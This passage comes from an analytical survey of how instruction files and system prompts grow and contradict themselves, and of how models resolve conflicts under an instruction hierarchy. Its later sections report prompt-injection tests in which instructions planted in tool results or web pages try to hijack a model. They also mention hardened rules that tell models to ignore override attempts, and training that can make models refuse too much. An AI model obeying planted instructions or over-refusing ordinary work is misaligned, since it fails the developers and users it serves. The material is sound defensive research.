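Fitting the formula to real files gave b = 0.222 and s = 0.072. With those values, the deletion hazard is 5.8% at the first commit, 2.4% at the fifth and 0.8% at the tenth, and S∞ is 74.5%. If a team adds six instructions per commit, then in the long run maintainers delete about 1.5 per commit and the file gains about 4.5. The table compares this with a file where the hazard stays at 3% regardless of age, which is roughly the best constant rate for the same data.

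| Commits | Instructions added | Remaining if the hazard falls with age | Remaining if the hazard stays at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 51 | 53 |
| 50 | 300 | 231 | 156 |
| 100 | 600 | 454 | 190 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 901 | 200 |

After ten commits the two files are almost the same length, so a file's early length doesn't show whether it will level off. The file with the constant hazard settles at about 200 instructions because deletions eventually match additions, while the other keeps growing because deletions never catch up.

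"Never" applies only to deleting individual instructions. The model leaves out cases where someone discards most of the file, which are common.

### Growth and rewrites in 1,867 repositories

Chakrabarti tested the model on instruction files for coding agents from 1,867 public GitHub repositories. A program split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, producing 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On 50 hand-labelled pairs of versions, all of the program's matches were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

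On average, a file's instruction count rose by as much as 226% over its history. Individual instructions grew only slightly longer. Excluding mass rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit.

The median file grew by only about 19%, according to one of the paper's data checks, so a minority of fast-growing files must account for much of the 226% average increase. Among repositories with more than one version, about 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them. The paper's claim that these files grow "nearly monotonically" is therefore too strong for the typical file.

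Instructions usually disappeared in bulk. Of roughly 125,000 disappearances, 67.2% happened in rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Smaller cuts, including single deletions, accounted for 40,355. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 31% of rewrites left the file with no instructions, which a maintainer can do without judging each line.

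Files usually started growing again after a rewrite. In 52 files with enough history before and after their first rewrite, the median instruction count fell by 73.1% at the rewrite. It had been growing by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and grew by 4.8% per commit after it, although the files were still well below their old size ten commits later. The evidence that growth sped up is weaker than the evidence that it resumed, because the increase in speed disappeared under one of three definitions of a rewrite.

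Rewrites do not appear more likely than other deletions to remove instructions that people later have to restore. Rewrites caused 67% of all disappearances, and of the additions that repeated an earlier instruction, a similar share (60%) restored one that a rewrite had removed.

Commit messages don't show that long files had stopped working: of 1,018 messages for rewrites, only 5% mentioned excessive length and none mentioned failure. Some tidying may instead follow a change of model. For example, OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their AGENTS.md files and prompts to avoid bloated context.

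These results come only from instruction files, and Chakrabarti states that none of them applies to system prompts. A vendor with regular releases and a team responsible for the prompt may behave differently, as Anthropic's cuts to its published Claude prompts suggest.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Nobody observed what the maintainers of these files remembered. The evidence for forgetting is that the deletion hazard falls with age in the predicted shape. Other causes could also make the hazard fall, and Chakrabarti compared four possible causes.

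| Explanation | Expected pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date | Older instructions face a higher hazard | The hazard fell with age |
| The file moves on to other subjects | Older instructions face a higher hazard | The hazard fell with age |
| Weak instructions go early and good ones remain | The hazard falls, with a particular curve | The curve fitted less well than geometric decay |
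| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a longer file | Total deletions stay flat as the file grows | Deletions rose, but more slowly than file size |

The results are strong evidence that neither of the first two explanations is the main cause. Fixed effort may contribute, but the hazard still fell with age after the analysis controlled for file size.

The third explanation is the most important rival because it would make the pattern fairly harmless. If maintainers quickly remove bad instructions and keep good ones, old instructions survive because they are good. In the main analysis, geometric decay fitted far better than the curve for this explanation, scoring 0.815 against −0.482, where 1 is a perfect fit and anything below zero is worse than a flat average. Under a second way of combining the repositories, the scores were much closer, at 0.658 and 0.543. A further test found that lasting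 differences between files explained only 4.8% of the decline, but that result is weak evidence about differences between instructions in the same file. Forgetting fits best, but the evidence doesn't rule out selection of good instructions as a substantial cause.

The prediction of growth depends less on this choice. With the fitted values, the selection curve also implies that the file grows without limit, only slightly more slowly than linearly. The choice matters more for judging whether the surviving instructions are useful.

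People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which supports the memory explanation if authors remember their reasons longer. Politeness could have the same effect, since a developer may hesitate to delete a colleague's line even when its purpose is obvious.

Only 0.9% of instructions contained a phrase that signals a reason, such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever included such a phrase had 33% fewer rewrites, after adjustment for size and age, but teams that write down reasons probably differ from other teams in many ways, so the reasons may not have caused the difference.

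### An experiment with recorded reasons

To test cause and effect, Chakrabarti ran a laboratory experiment in which AI models maintained prompts, and only some of the models had access to earlier reasons. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". Chakrabarti hid those instructions from the maintainer and gave it only a vague description of the task.

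In each round, one model wrote an answer using the current prompt, and a program checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements. If it failed, the maintainer received a general complaint. For example, the complaint might say that the number of sentences was wrong but not give the correct number. The maintainer could add or delete instructions but not reword them. Each round used a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled both roles.

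In one version of the experiment, the maintainer attached a comment to every instruction. Each comment used a fixed form to record the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence for that guess, what would prove it wrong, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers read these comments, but the harness removed them before the prompt reached the model writing the answers.

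The main run had 184 tasks and lasted 51 rounds. Tasks originally had an average of 2.2 instructions, and excess size is the percentage by which a prompt exceeded that number.

| Maintainer | Final instructions | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic, irrelevant comments | 5.3 | +147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments recording reasons | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

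Comments removed almost all of the excess. The absolute difference was about four sentences, and the first figure was uncertain by roughly 105 percentage points either way.

The last column shows that both kinds of maintainer ended up with prompts that missed more than half of the hidden requirements. The original instructions met 85.6% of them, and an empty prompt met 22.2%. The comments kept the prompts short but didn't help the maintainers discover what the tasks needed. The longer prompts also performed no worse than the short ones, which gives little support to the paper's claim that prompts grow until agents stop functioning, though a prompt with seven instructions is too short to test that claim properly.

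In a shorter run of 15 rounds, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks ended up with prompts that were just as small but met about five percentage points fewer requirements. Relevant reasons therefore seem to help maintainers keep the right instructions, while almost any set of notes may discourage them from adding more. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the fixed fields, nearly all of the reduction in size disappeared, so a team that starts adding loose remarks to its prompt shouldn't expect the same result.

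Stronger models added more. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's prompts were 1.7 times the size of the original, while those of Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, were 6.7 times the size. Comments helped Opus 5 more than Haiku in absolute terms and raised the share of requirements met by about eight points. With comments, Opus 5's prompts grew less but still reached roughly 3.2 times the original size.

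Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real instruction files, which averaged 111 instructions before their maintainers cut them to an average of 27. One model reconstructed a reason for each instruction from the repository's history before the cut, and another used those reasons to prune the old file. Two more models judged the results on 37 coding tasks, using only the rules that the maintainers had kept.

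| Version of the file | Average instructions | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with reasons worked better than pruning without them, but it scored only about two points higher than the untouched file and removed just 17% of the instructions. The maintainers' rewrite removed three-quarters of the file and lost less than five points. A team that pays for every token might accept that loss. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve automated deletions and that safety rules be left alone, because a reason can look obsolete and still be valid.

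### Earlier studies of prompts in application code

Before instruction files were common, researchers studied the prompts that developers write into their applications' source code. These prompts are closer to a product's system prompt than instruction files are, but most of the evidence comes from open-source projects and older models.

In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do searched Python files collected in January 2024 from GitHub projects that called language models. They found 6,042 comments in which developers admitted to leaving something unfinished or badly done, and classified a sample of 998 by hand. Only 66 of these (6.6%) concerned prompts; one was a reminder to fix cases where a prompt became too long. Prompts were still the largest category specific to language models, ahead of model settings (45) and software frameworks (43). Most of the sample fell outside these categories.

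The study's abstract reports that 54.49% of the debt comments "stem from OpenAI integrations". This figure is the share of debt comments found in files that used OpenAI's interface and no other listed model or framework. It doesn't measure debt from prompt design, which the abstract names a few lines later as the main source of debt specific to language models. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's interface causes unusual amounts of debt, because those files contained 58% of all the comments in the study.

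In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) classified 1,463 changes across 1,262 changed prompts in 243 established Python projects. Additions were more than three times as common as removals, at 30.1% of changes compared with 8.8%. Another 25.5% altered the meaning of existing text, and 17.4% reworded it without changing the meaning.

Developers added instructions and constraints about how to do a task nearly four times as often as they removed them, but they added and removed background information equally often. Evidently developers delete prompt text when they can see that it is no longer needed, and an outdated fact is easier to recognise than an unnecessary rule. This fits Chakrabarti's argument, although two coders working separately agreed on only 65% of the labels on average.

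Many prompts seem to get longer because products gain features, not only because developers patch them. About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt added a feature to the software, while 19% fixed a bug. These proportions are rough because a language model sorted the commits, using a method that was right only about half the time in earlier work.

Developers rarely explained their prompt changes. Of 931 commit messages, 204 mentioned the prompt change, but only 62 of those, or about 7% of all the messages, gave any specific detail. The other 142 were as vague as "Update prompts". Tafreshipour and colleagues also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt inconsistent. In one, a developer cut the amount of code to generate at a time from 400 lines to 150 near the top of the prompt, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end.

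The researchers then tried to check whether prompt changes had worked as intended. Of 101 projects with documented changes, they could run suitable tests or examples in only seven. In four of those, the model's answers changed as the developers wanted. In two they didn't change at all, and in the seventh they changed in a way the developers hadn't intended.

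## Contradictions inside a prompt and how they are found

The developer who cut a request from 400 lines of code to 150 created a contradiction by overlooking a second mention of the number, "the next 400 lines", at the end of the prompt. Instructions can interfere with each other in several other ways, some of them hard to spot when reading the prompt. The table gives five kinds of interference, with invented examples from a shop's prompt. The categories come largely from Mason's *Arbiter* (2026), which describes a method for checking the prompts of coding agents.

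| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | "Always refund damaged goods at once." / "Never issue refunds in chat." | No reply about damaged goods can obey both |
| Overlapping scope | "Be brief." / "Acknowledge the customer's frustration first." | Both govern how a reply opens, and each makes the other harder |
| Unclear priority | "IMPORTANT: save the customer's time." / "IMPORTANT: check every detail of the order." | Nothing ranks them when they clash |
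| Hidden dependency | "Check the order number before refunding." / "Do not ask customers for order details." | One rule needs information that the other may keep from the model |
| Duplicates that drift apart | "Returns within 30 days." / "Customers have 28 days to return goods." | Someone updated one copy and missed the other |

The categories are not always easy to separate. Harrow Lamps has one instruction not to apologise and another to acknowledge the customer's frustration. A model can follow both with careful wording ("That must have been annoying"), so the pair is strictly an overlap, but a reply that follows one instruction closely may easily break the other.

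### A scheduling prompt with two conflicts

OpenAI published *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) on August 7, 2025, in its Cookbook, a public collection of guides for developers. The guide's "Instruction following" section presents a system prompt for CareFlow Assistant, which books appointments for a healthcare startup. The prompt is an illustration written to cause trouble, not text from a real product.

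The copy in OpenAI's code repository sets four priority levels, from Red (an appointment within two hours) to Green (within seven days). Two pairs of rules conflict.

| Rule | Conflicting rule | OpenAI's repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Never schedule an appointment without explicit patient consent recorded in the chart" | For Red and Orange cases, "auto-assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient" | Assign the slot "after informing the patient of your actions" |
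| "Always look up the patient profile before taking any other actions" | In an emergency, direct the patient to call 911 immediately | Skip the lookup in an emergency and go straight to the 911 advice |

Each of these rules is defensible alone. Recording consent protects the patient's choice, and booking at once protects an urgent patient from delay.

The emergency repair works because it puts the exception next to the rule about calling 911. The consent repair is weaker because it has the model tell patients about a booking without requiring it to get and record their consent. A model that informs a Red patient and then books the slot could still break the consent rule. A complete repair would either require consent before every booking or exempt urgent cases. Someone at the clinic would have to decide which, because rewording the prompt can't settle it.

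Kotha and colleagues write that contradictory prompts can be more damaging to GPT-5 than to other models. They say GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens (text it generates while working towards an answer) trying to reconcile the conflicting instructions, rather than picking one at random. Those tokens cost money and delay the reply, but the guide gives no figure for how many a conflict uses. It also reports, again without figures, that several early users found contradictions in their prompt libraries and got much better results after removing them. OpenAI's guide for the next model, GPT-5.1, also recommends checking for conflicting instructions when behaviour goes wrong.

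### Whether a model reports a conflict

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models point out contradictions in their instructions, using user requests instead of system prompts. The team wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, reviews and similar texts. GPT-4o added detailed requirements and then others that contradicted them, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences", and human annotators corrected the results.

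The best models did well when asked directly whether a request contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 49%. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two lengths, but 74.6% when they differed, such as a required phrase and a required style.

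The models mentioned far fewer conflicts when they were only asked to carry out the request. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Even the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alerted the user in only 45%.

Mason argues that a model can't detect a conflict while resolving it. The results from He and colleagues support the weaker claim that a model which can find a conflict when asked will often not report it during ordinary work. A company therefore has to run detection as a separate job. Detection is also likely to be harder in a system prompt than in the test requests, which averaged only 139 words before the researchers added the conflicts.

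### How Arbiter checks pairs of instructions

Arbiter has one procedure that follows fixed rules and another that gives models a free hand. Mason applied the rule-based procedure to a vendor's product prompt, the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50, as it stood in February 2026. It has four steps:

1. Split the prompt into blocks, each a continuous passage. Claude Code's prompt gave 56.
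2. Label each block by scope (the topics or tools it governs) and by force (whether it is a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information). Two further labels record its category, such as security, and its tier in the system.
3. Filter the pairs of blocks, keeping those whose labels make interference possible.
4. Apply rules to the remaining pairs, looking for contradictions, overlaps, unclear priorities, hidden dependencies and word-for-word copies.

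In the Harrow Lamps prompt, "Do not apologise" is a prohibition and "always acknowledge the customer's frustration first" is a mandate. Because both are about tone and their forces are opposed, the procedure passes the pair on for checking. It would never compare either line with the 30-day returns rule, which has nothing to do with tone.

The filter matters because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of blocks. A prompt with n blocks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 56 blocks give 1,540 pairs and 112 blocks give 6,216. Adding one block to the original 56 creates 56 new pairs. This growth also makes a patch hard to check by eye, because the author writes one line but would have to compare it with every existing block.

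Testing 1,540 pairs against five rules would take 7,700 checks. Mason gives a figure of about 15,680, which is 56 × 56 × 5 and so counts every pair twice and each block against itself. Filtering leaves 100 to 200 relevant pairs. Ordinary code can check for copied text and ambiguous priority markers at no cost, while checks for the other three rules use a language model at least in part.

Mason calls the procedure exhaustive within its search frame, but it can still miss conflicts. If someone gives a block the wrong scope, the filter may discard a conflicting pair. Checking pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three rules. Suppose a prompt requires three bullet points, at least 20 words in each, and no more than 50 words in total. A model can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three. Checking every group of three among 56 blocks would take 27,720 comparisons.

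### Twenty-one patterns in Claude Code

Mason reports 21 interference patterns: four direct contradictions, 13 overlaps, two unclear priorities and two hidden dependencies.

All four contradictions concern TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a task list. Two passages told the model to use it all the time, one with the words "ALWAYS use". The instructions for commits and for pull requests (proposed changes that await review) each contained "NEVER use TodoWrite". Each mandate conflicts with both prohibitions, so one fault is counted as four contradictions. Limiting the mandates to work other than commits and pull requests would remove them all.

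Mason rates these pairs critical, defined as "structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behavior". That seems too strong. People usually read a narrow rule as an exception to a general one, and a model may do the same.

Many of the overlaps are duplicates that had not yet diverged. For example, a general section of the prompt, the description of the Edit tool and the description of the Write tool all contained the rule to read a file before changing it, in slightly different words. The copies agreed in February, but anyone who changed the rule later would have to find all three. One of the hidden dependencies involves plan mode, in which the agent plans work without carrying it out. Plan mode restricted the file-editing tools, and a general rule barred the agent from using the command line instead. Together, these rules left the agent with no permitted way to change a file, which may well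 have been intentional.

According to Mason, a program could detect 20 of the 21 patterns with static checks, which compare labels and need no language model. The paper's text identifies the plan-mode problem as the exception, but its table marks a different pattern, a clash between concise answers and the extra output that TodoWrite produces. That count also depends on someone first turning the prose into labels such as "mandate, TodoWrite" and "prohibition, TodoWrite", which a program can then easily match.

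Mason did that labelling by hand, and no second person checked it. The 21 patterns are both the reported result and the answer key for the automated checker. The study therefore can't show how many patterns the checker would miss in a new prompt or how many it would flag wrongly.

### Open-ended findings and the October corrections

The other procedure has no fixed rules. Mason gave a language model the whole prompt with a vague request to note anything interesting, then passed its findings to a different model with an instruction not to repeat them, and so on. Mason applied this to three vendors' coding agents and got 152 findings: 116 for Claude Code, 15 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 21 for Google's Gemini CLI. The total recorded cost was about 27 cents.

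The models also rated their own findings. They put 41 of the 152 in the lowest category, "curious", and 14 in the highest, "alarming". In October 2026, after an external review and an audit of the stored data, Mason corrected three statements about the method:

- **When the search stopped.** The first version gave the same stopping rule for all three products: three models in a row had to report that another pass wasn't worthwhile. Only the Claude Code search followed that rule. The other two stopped after a single model said so.
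- **Who checked the findings.** The first version cited human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. Mason had recorded no human verdict on any finding, and the models couldn't confirm each other's work because they had orders not to repeat it.
- **Why the models found different things.** The first version concluded that different models discover different kinds of problem. The instruction not to repeat findings could explain that by itself, and Mason never ran the same model several times for comparison.

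The most serious problem is the lack of human verdicts, because without them nobody knows what share of the 152 findings are real. A stopping rule that ends the search too early can also miss many findings. In the Claude Code search, the sixth model added only five, but the seventh added 20.

### Single-document, flat and modular prompts

Mason also compared how the three products organised their prompts, and suggests that each arrangement has a characteristic fault.

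| Product and arrangement | Lines | Typical fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: one large document | 1,490 | Contradictions where separately written parts meet | The TodoWrite rules |
| Codex CLI: short and flat | 298 | Few serious conflicts, at the price of fewer features | The agent tracks plan steps one at a time but can run tools in parallel |
| Gemini CLI: modules joined at run time | 245 | Gaps or clashes between modules that work separately | A sentence of explanation before every tool call, but fewer than three lines of output |

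In the most serious Gemini finding, Mason concludes that every saved preference is bound to disappear when a conversation grows too long and the harness has the model summarise it. The save_memory tool stores users' preferences, but the summary replaces the earlier conversation and its fixed format has no field for them. Mason read the prompt without running a session, though, and a harness could reload the preferences from outside the summary.

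The paper's abstract calls this finding independently confirmed because Google had reported and fixed a bug in the same summarising system. That bug was an infinite loop, and the fix added no field for preferences. Google's report confirms that the summarising system had a fault, but not that preferences disappeared.

Mason acknowledges that the link between arrangement and fault is only a hypothesis, because there is only one prompt of each kind. Claude Code's prompt was also about five times as long as the others and was examined by ten models, compared with two for Codex and three for Gemini. Mason assembled the Gemini prompt with every optional feature switched on, so users may never encounter some of its conflicts. Anthropic has since rearranged Claude Code's prompt, which by version 2.1.71 had 12 sections and no longer included most of the tool definitions in its text. All three products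 shared one tension, between instructions to keep working until the task is done and instructions to ask before acting.

### Conflicts in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files

Developers' own instruction files are far more numerous than vendors' prompts, and they have the same problem. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of these files, each from a different popular open-source project. A "smell" is programmers' slang for a surface sign of a possible deeper problem. The researchers derived six smells from 14 articles of advice, most by individual developers and the rest by companies such as Anthropic and GitHub.

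The researchers counted a file as bloated if it had 200 lines or more, and as fossilised if nobody had changed it since the commit that created it. For the other four smells, they gave each file to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with a separate prompt for each smell. One researcher then reviewed whatever the model flagged.

| Smell | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
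| Rules that a formatting or checking program already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| 200 lines or more | 42 | Set by threshold |
| Instructions for rare tasks, loaded in every session | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | 28 | 16 |
| No changes since creation | 24 | Set by threshold |
| References to other documents with no explanation | 16 | 14 |

The headline total of 207 smells includes 24 that the reviewer rejected. The fossil test is also crude, because an unchanged file might be correct.

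Conflicts were the hardest smell to detect, and only 57% of the flagged cases were real. The confirmed rate of 16 files in 100 could still be too low, because the reviewer checked only what the model had flagged. In one confirmed case, the inkline project's file gave the location of components as `packages/ui/components` in one section and `packages/components` in another. It looks like the two sections once matched, and only one was updated after someone moved the folder.

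Conflicts were more common in long files. Of the files with confirmed conflicts, 81% were over the 200-line threshold, compared with 42% of the whole sample. This would be expected because longer files contain more pairs of instructions that could conflict, but dos Santos and colleagues didn't test whether length was the cause.

### From a flagged conflict to a failure

Simple checkers can flag so much that their results are little help in deciding what to fix. When Patsakis and colleagues ran PromptLint, an off-the-shelf rule-based checker, on their 407 vendor prompts, it reported vague quantifiers in 87% and inconsistent terminology in 81%. It also flagged four files for secrets, but manual inspection found no credentials.

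Neither Mason nor dos Santos and colleagues measured whether the conflicts they found made an agent fail. The closest evidence comes from skills, packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 575 skills in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one.

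The researchers then built 49 tasks, each designed so that the obvious solution would run into a specific inconsistency. Three models attempted each task three times with the original skill and three times with a version that fixed only that inconsistency. The score is the share of automatic checks that the agent's work passed.

| Model | Score with original skill | Score with repaired skill | Runs in which the agent followed the fault and failed a check |
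|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% |

Even on tasks built to expose the fault, most runs did not fail because of it. DeepSeek's model scored the same with and without the repair on 30 of the 49 tasks. The agents read the skill in 97% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did after reading it. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer failures, because many requests don't involve the faulty part.

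The kind of inconsistency also mattered. Of the 97 runs in which an agent failed because it followed a fault, 41 involved documentation that described something the code couldn't do. When documentation and code contradicted each other about the same behaviour, agents worked around the problem in 13 of 18 cases. Eighteen cases is a small sample, but the results give a team with a long list of flagged lines some reason to check false claims about tools first.

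## Which instruction a model follows when two conflict

AI companies train their models to settle some conflicts between instructions by rank, so that a developer's instruction prevails over a user's. But a vendor's patches are mostly in the same instruction layer and have the same rank. The evidence on conflicts between equally ranked instructions comes from laboratory tests, and their results differ on whether models tend to follow the earlier or the later instruction.

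### How OpenAI ranks instructions

The instruction hierarchy goes back to a 2024 paper of that name by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, which proposed that models rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the OpenAI team showed that models without special training treat all these sources alike. The team then generated artificial conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prefer the higher-ranked instruction. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, reports that the trained model followed the ranking more closely and better resisted prompt injection, in which outside text such as a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

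OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, now has a longer ranking. The table shows the levels in the October 27, 2025 edition, with examples from Harrow Lamps.

| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Do not help anyone build a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Rules that depend on the user's age |
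| Developer | The company building the product | "Never refund more than $200" |
| User | The person using the product | "Can I have my $240 back?" |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | An order hidden in a web page |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further update in August 2026, but none of the main changes listed there concerns the ranking.

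OpenAI wants the model to gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Users can override many of OpenAI's defaults. For example, OpenAI says that a user who asks for a comic roasting should generally get one, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than the request.

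OpenAI uses "system message" only for text that it adds itself. Harrow's own lines are part of a system prompt in the wider sense, but in OpenAI's terms they would be developer instructions.

### Two patches usually have the same rank

Under the hierarchy, Harrow's $200 limit prevails in the dispute over the cracked lamp because it is a developer instruction and the customer's request is a user instruction. The hierarchy can't determine whether the assistant should sound sorry, because "Do not apologise" and "always acknowledge the customer's frustration first" are both developer instructions. Nor can it resolve the conflict between the TodoWrite rules in Claude Code's prompt, which all came from Anthropic.

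The Model Spec has a tie-break for instructions of equal rank, but it is unclear how it applies to two lines in one message. One sentence gives precedence to "a later instruction at the same authority", which would let a patch at the bottom of the prompt override earlier lines. The detailed definition mentions only "an instruction in a later message at the same level". By that definition, Codex replaces its old permissions when it appends a new permissions message, but a line added to an existing message doesn't clearly replace anything.

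Even on the broader reading, "later" refers to position rather than date. If a team puts its newest fix near the top of the file, an older line further down would take priority.

### Training on conflicts between layers

Two 2025 papers reported that models often broke the instruction hierarchy. *Control Illusion*, by Geng and colleagues, tested six leading models on pairs of incompatible constraints, such as a system message asking for at least 10 sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. GPT-4o followed the designated priority only 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt emphasised it. *IHEval*, by Zhang and colleagues, added conflicts involving conversation history and tool outputs, and the best open-source model resolved 48% of conflicts correctly. Both figures appear in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, but they describe old models, and GPT-4o has not been available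 in ChatGPT since February 2026.

Geng and colleagues also found that social cues influenced models more than message roles did. For example, when one user message contained conflicting constraints, models tended to follow the one attributed to a CEO over the one attributed to an intern. Zeng looked for an explanation inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Using an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts, Zeng estimated how strongly the words of each instruction push the model towards the first token of its answer.

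When system and user instructions conflicted, they pushed in opposite directions for 25.6% of prompts, compared with 16.4% when the prompt instead presented one constraint as the majority view. But the system instruction had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority view had at least as much as the competing constraint in 71.0%. The model apparently detected many system-user conflicts without favouring the system instruction, though a first token is limited evidence about a whole answer.

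Companies have since built larger training sets. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's, which the company uses for reinforcement learning. One difficulty was that a model may fail a test because it can't carry out the instruction, not because it chose the wrong one. Another was that a model can learn to refuse too much. After training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of capability. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* gives a safety reason for this work, attributing disallowed answers, leaks of private information and successful prompt injections to the same root cause, a model following the wrong instruction.

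*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) identified a gap in this kind of training data. The paper divides a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how. In "Summarize this paper in exactly 3 bullets", the summary is the goal and the bullet count is the constraint. *IH-Challenge* and a similar NVIDIA dataset, HieraSuite, contain conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

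To fill the gap, the researchers paired instructions that each operate on the other. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The model returns the user's message, unaltered, inside tags if it follows the higher-ranked system message, and returns the system message with its case swapped if it follows the user. A short program can compute both answers, so nobody has to judge the responses.

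Chen and colleagues trained two models on 9,544 of these conflicts and measured conflict resistance:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict ÷ score without one

Resistance is a model's pass rate when a conflict is present divided by its normal pass rate, so a model that passes 60% of tasks with a conflict and 80% normally has a resistance of 75%. Across four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, Qwen3.5-9B's average resistance rose by 34.3 points and Gemma4-12B-it's by 19.4. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

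Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite also beat training on that part alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. However, this increased the training data from 6,306 examples to 15,850, so some of the gain may come from quantity. In a few categories, resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

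In this training, the model learns to treat the lower-ranked message as content to process. The training doesn't help when both instructions come from the same developer.

### Recent models against users and tools

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested how well the ranking holds in 32 model configurations. They wrote 2,688 laboratory scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave, such as an order hidden in a product description. Each model attempted every scenario five times. Programs scored the replies, with help from a language-model judge in 1,103 scenarios.

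| Conflict | All models | Closed models | Open-weight models | All models, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 84.6% | 88.7% | 78.6% | 96.6% |
| User against tool output | 69.6% | 79.3% | 55.5% | 98.3% |

The figures are average shares of scenarios in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, and individual results vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted 5.4% of them. GPT-5.4 followed the higher-ranked instruction in 98.3% of conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

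Models followed some guardrail rules much less often than others. On average, they obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of trials, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%.

Stronger wording improved compliance when McCauley and colleagues tested three versions of 99 system rules. Average compliance was 78.3% with a plain statement of the rule and 93.2% with extra clauses, including one telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. The third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and average compliance was 85.0%. A reply could fail this version by following the rule but refusing in different words, so the drop doesn't show that the rule itself became weaker.

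These results suggest that the stronger models usually follow a clear system prompt when a user contradicts it. But none of the scenarios includes two conflicting instructions in the same system prompt.

### Separating position, role and label

The closest test of two conflicting patches comes from Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*. They point out that a system prompt comes first, has a different role label from a user's message, and reads like a policy, so any of these differences could explain why a model ignores it. Their benchmark, WhoWins, keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and varies only how it reaches the model.

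WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios. The model has to choose a tool, a place to save a file, an output format or the order of three steps, or decide whether to refuse an action. Each scenario has up to five instructions that can't all be followed, such as five styles for naming the fields in a file. The instructions come from five sources:

- an operator's policy, in the system message;
- a repository's configuration, in the same system message;
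- the user;
- a tool result;
- a note saved from an earlier session.

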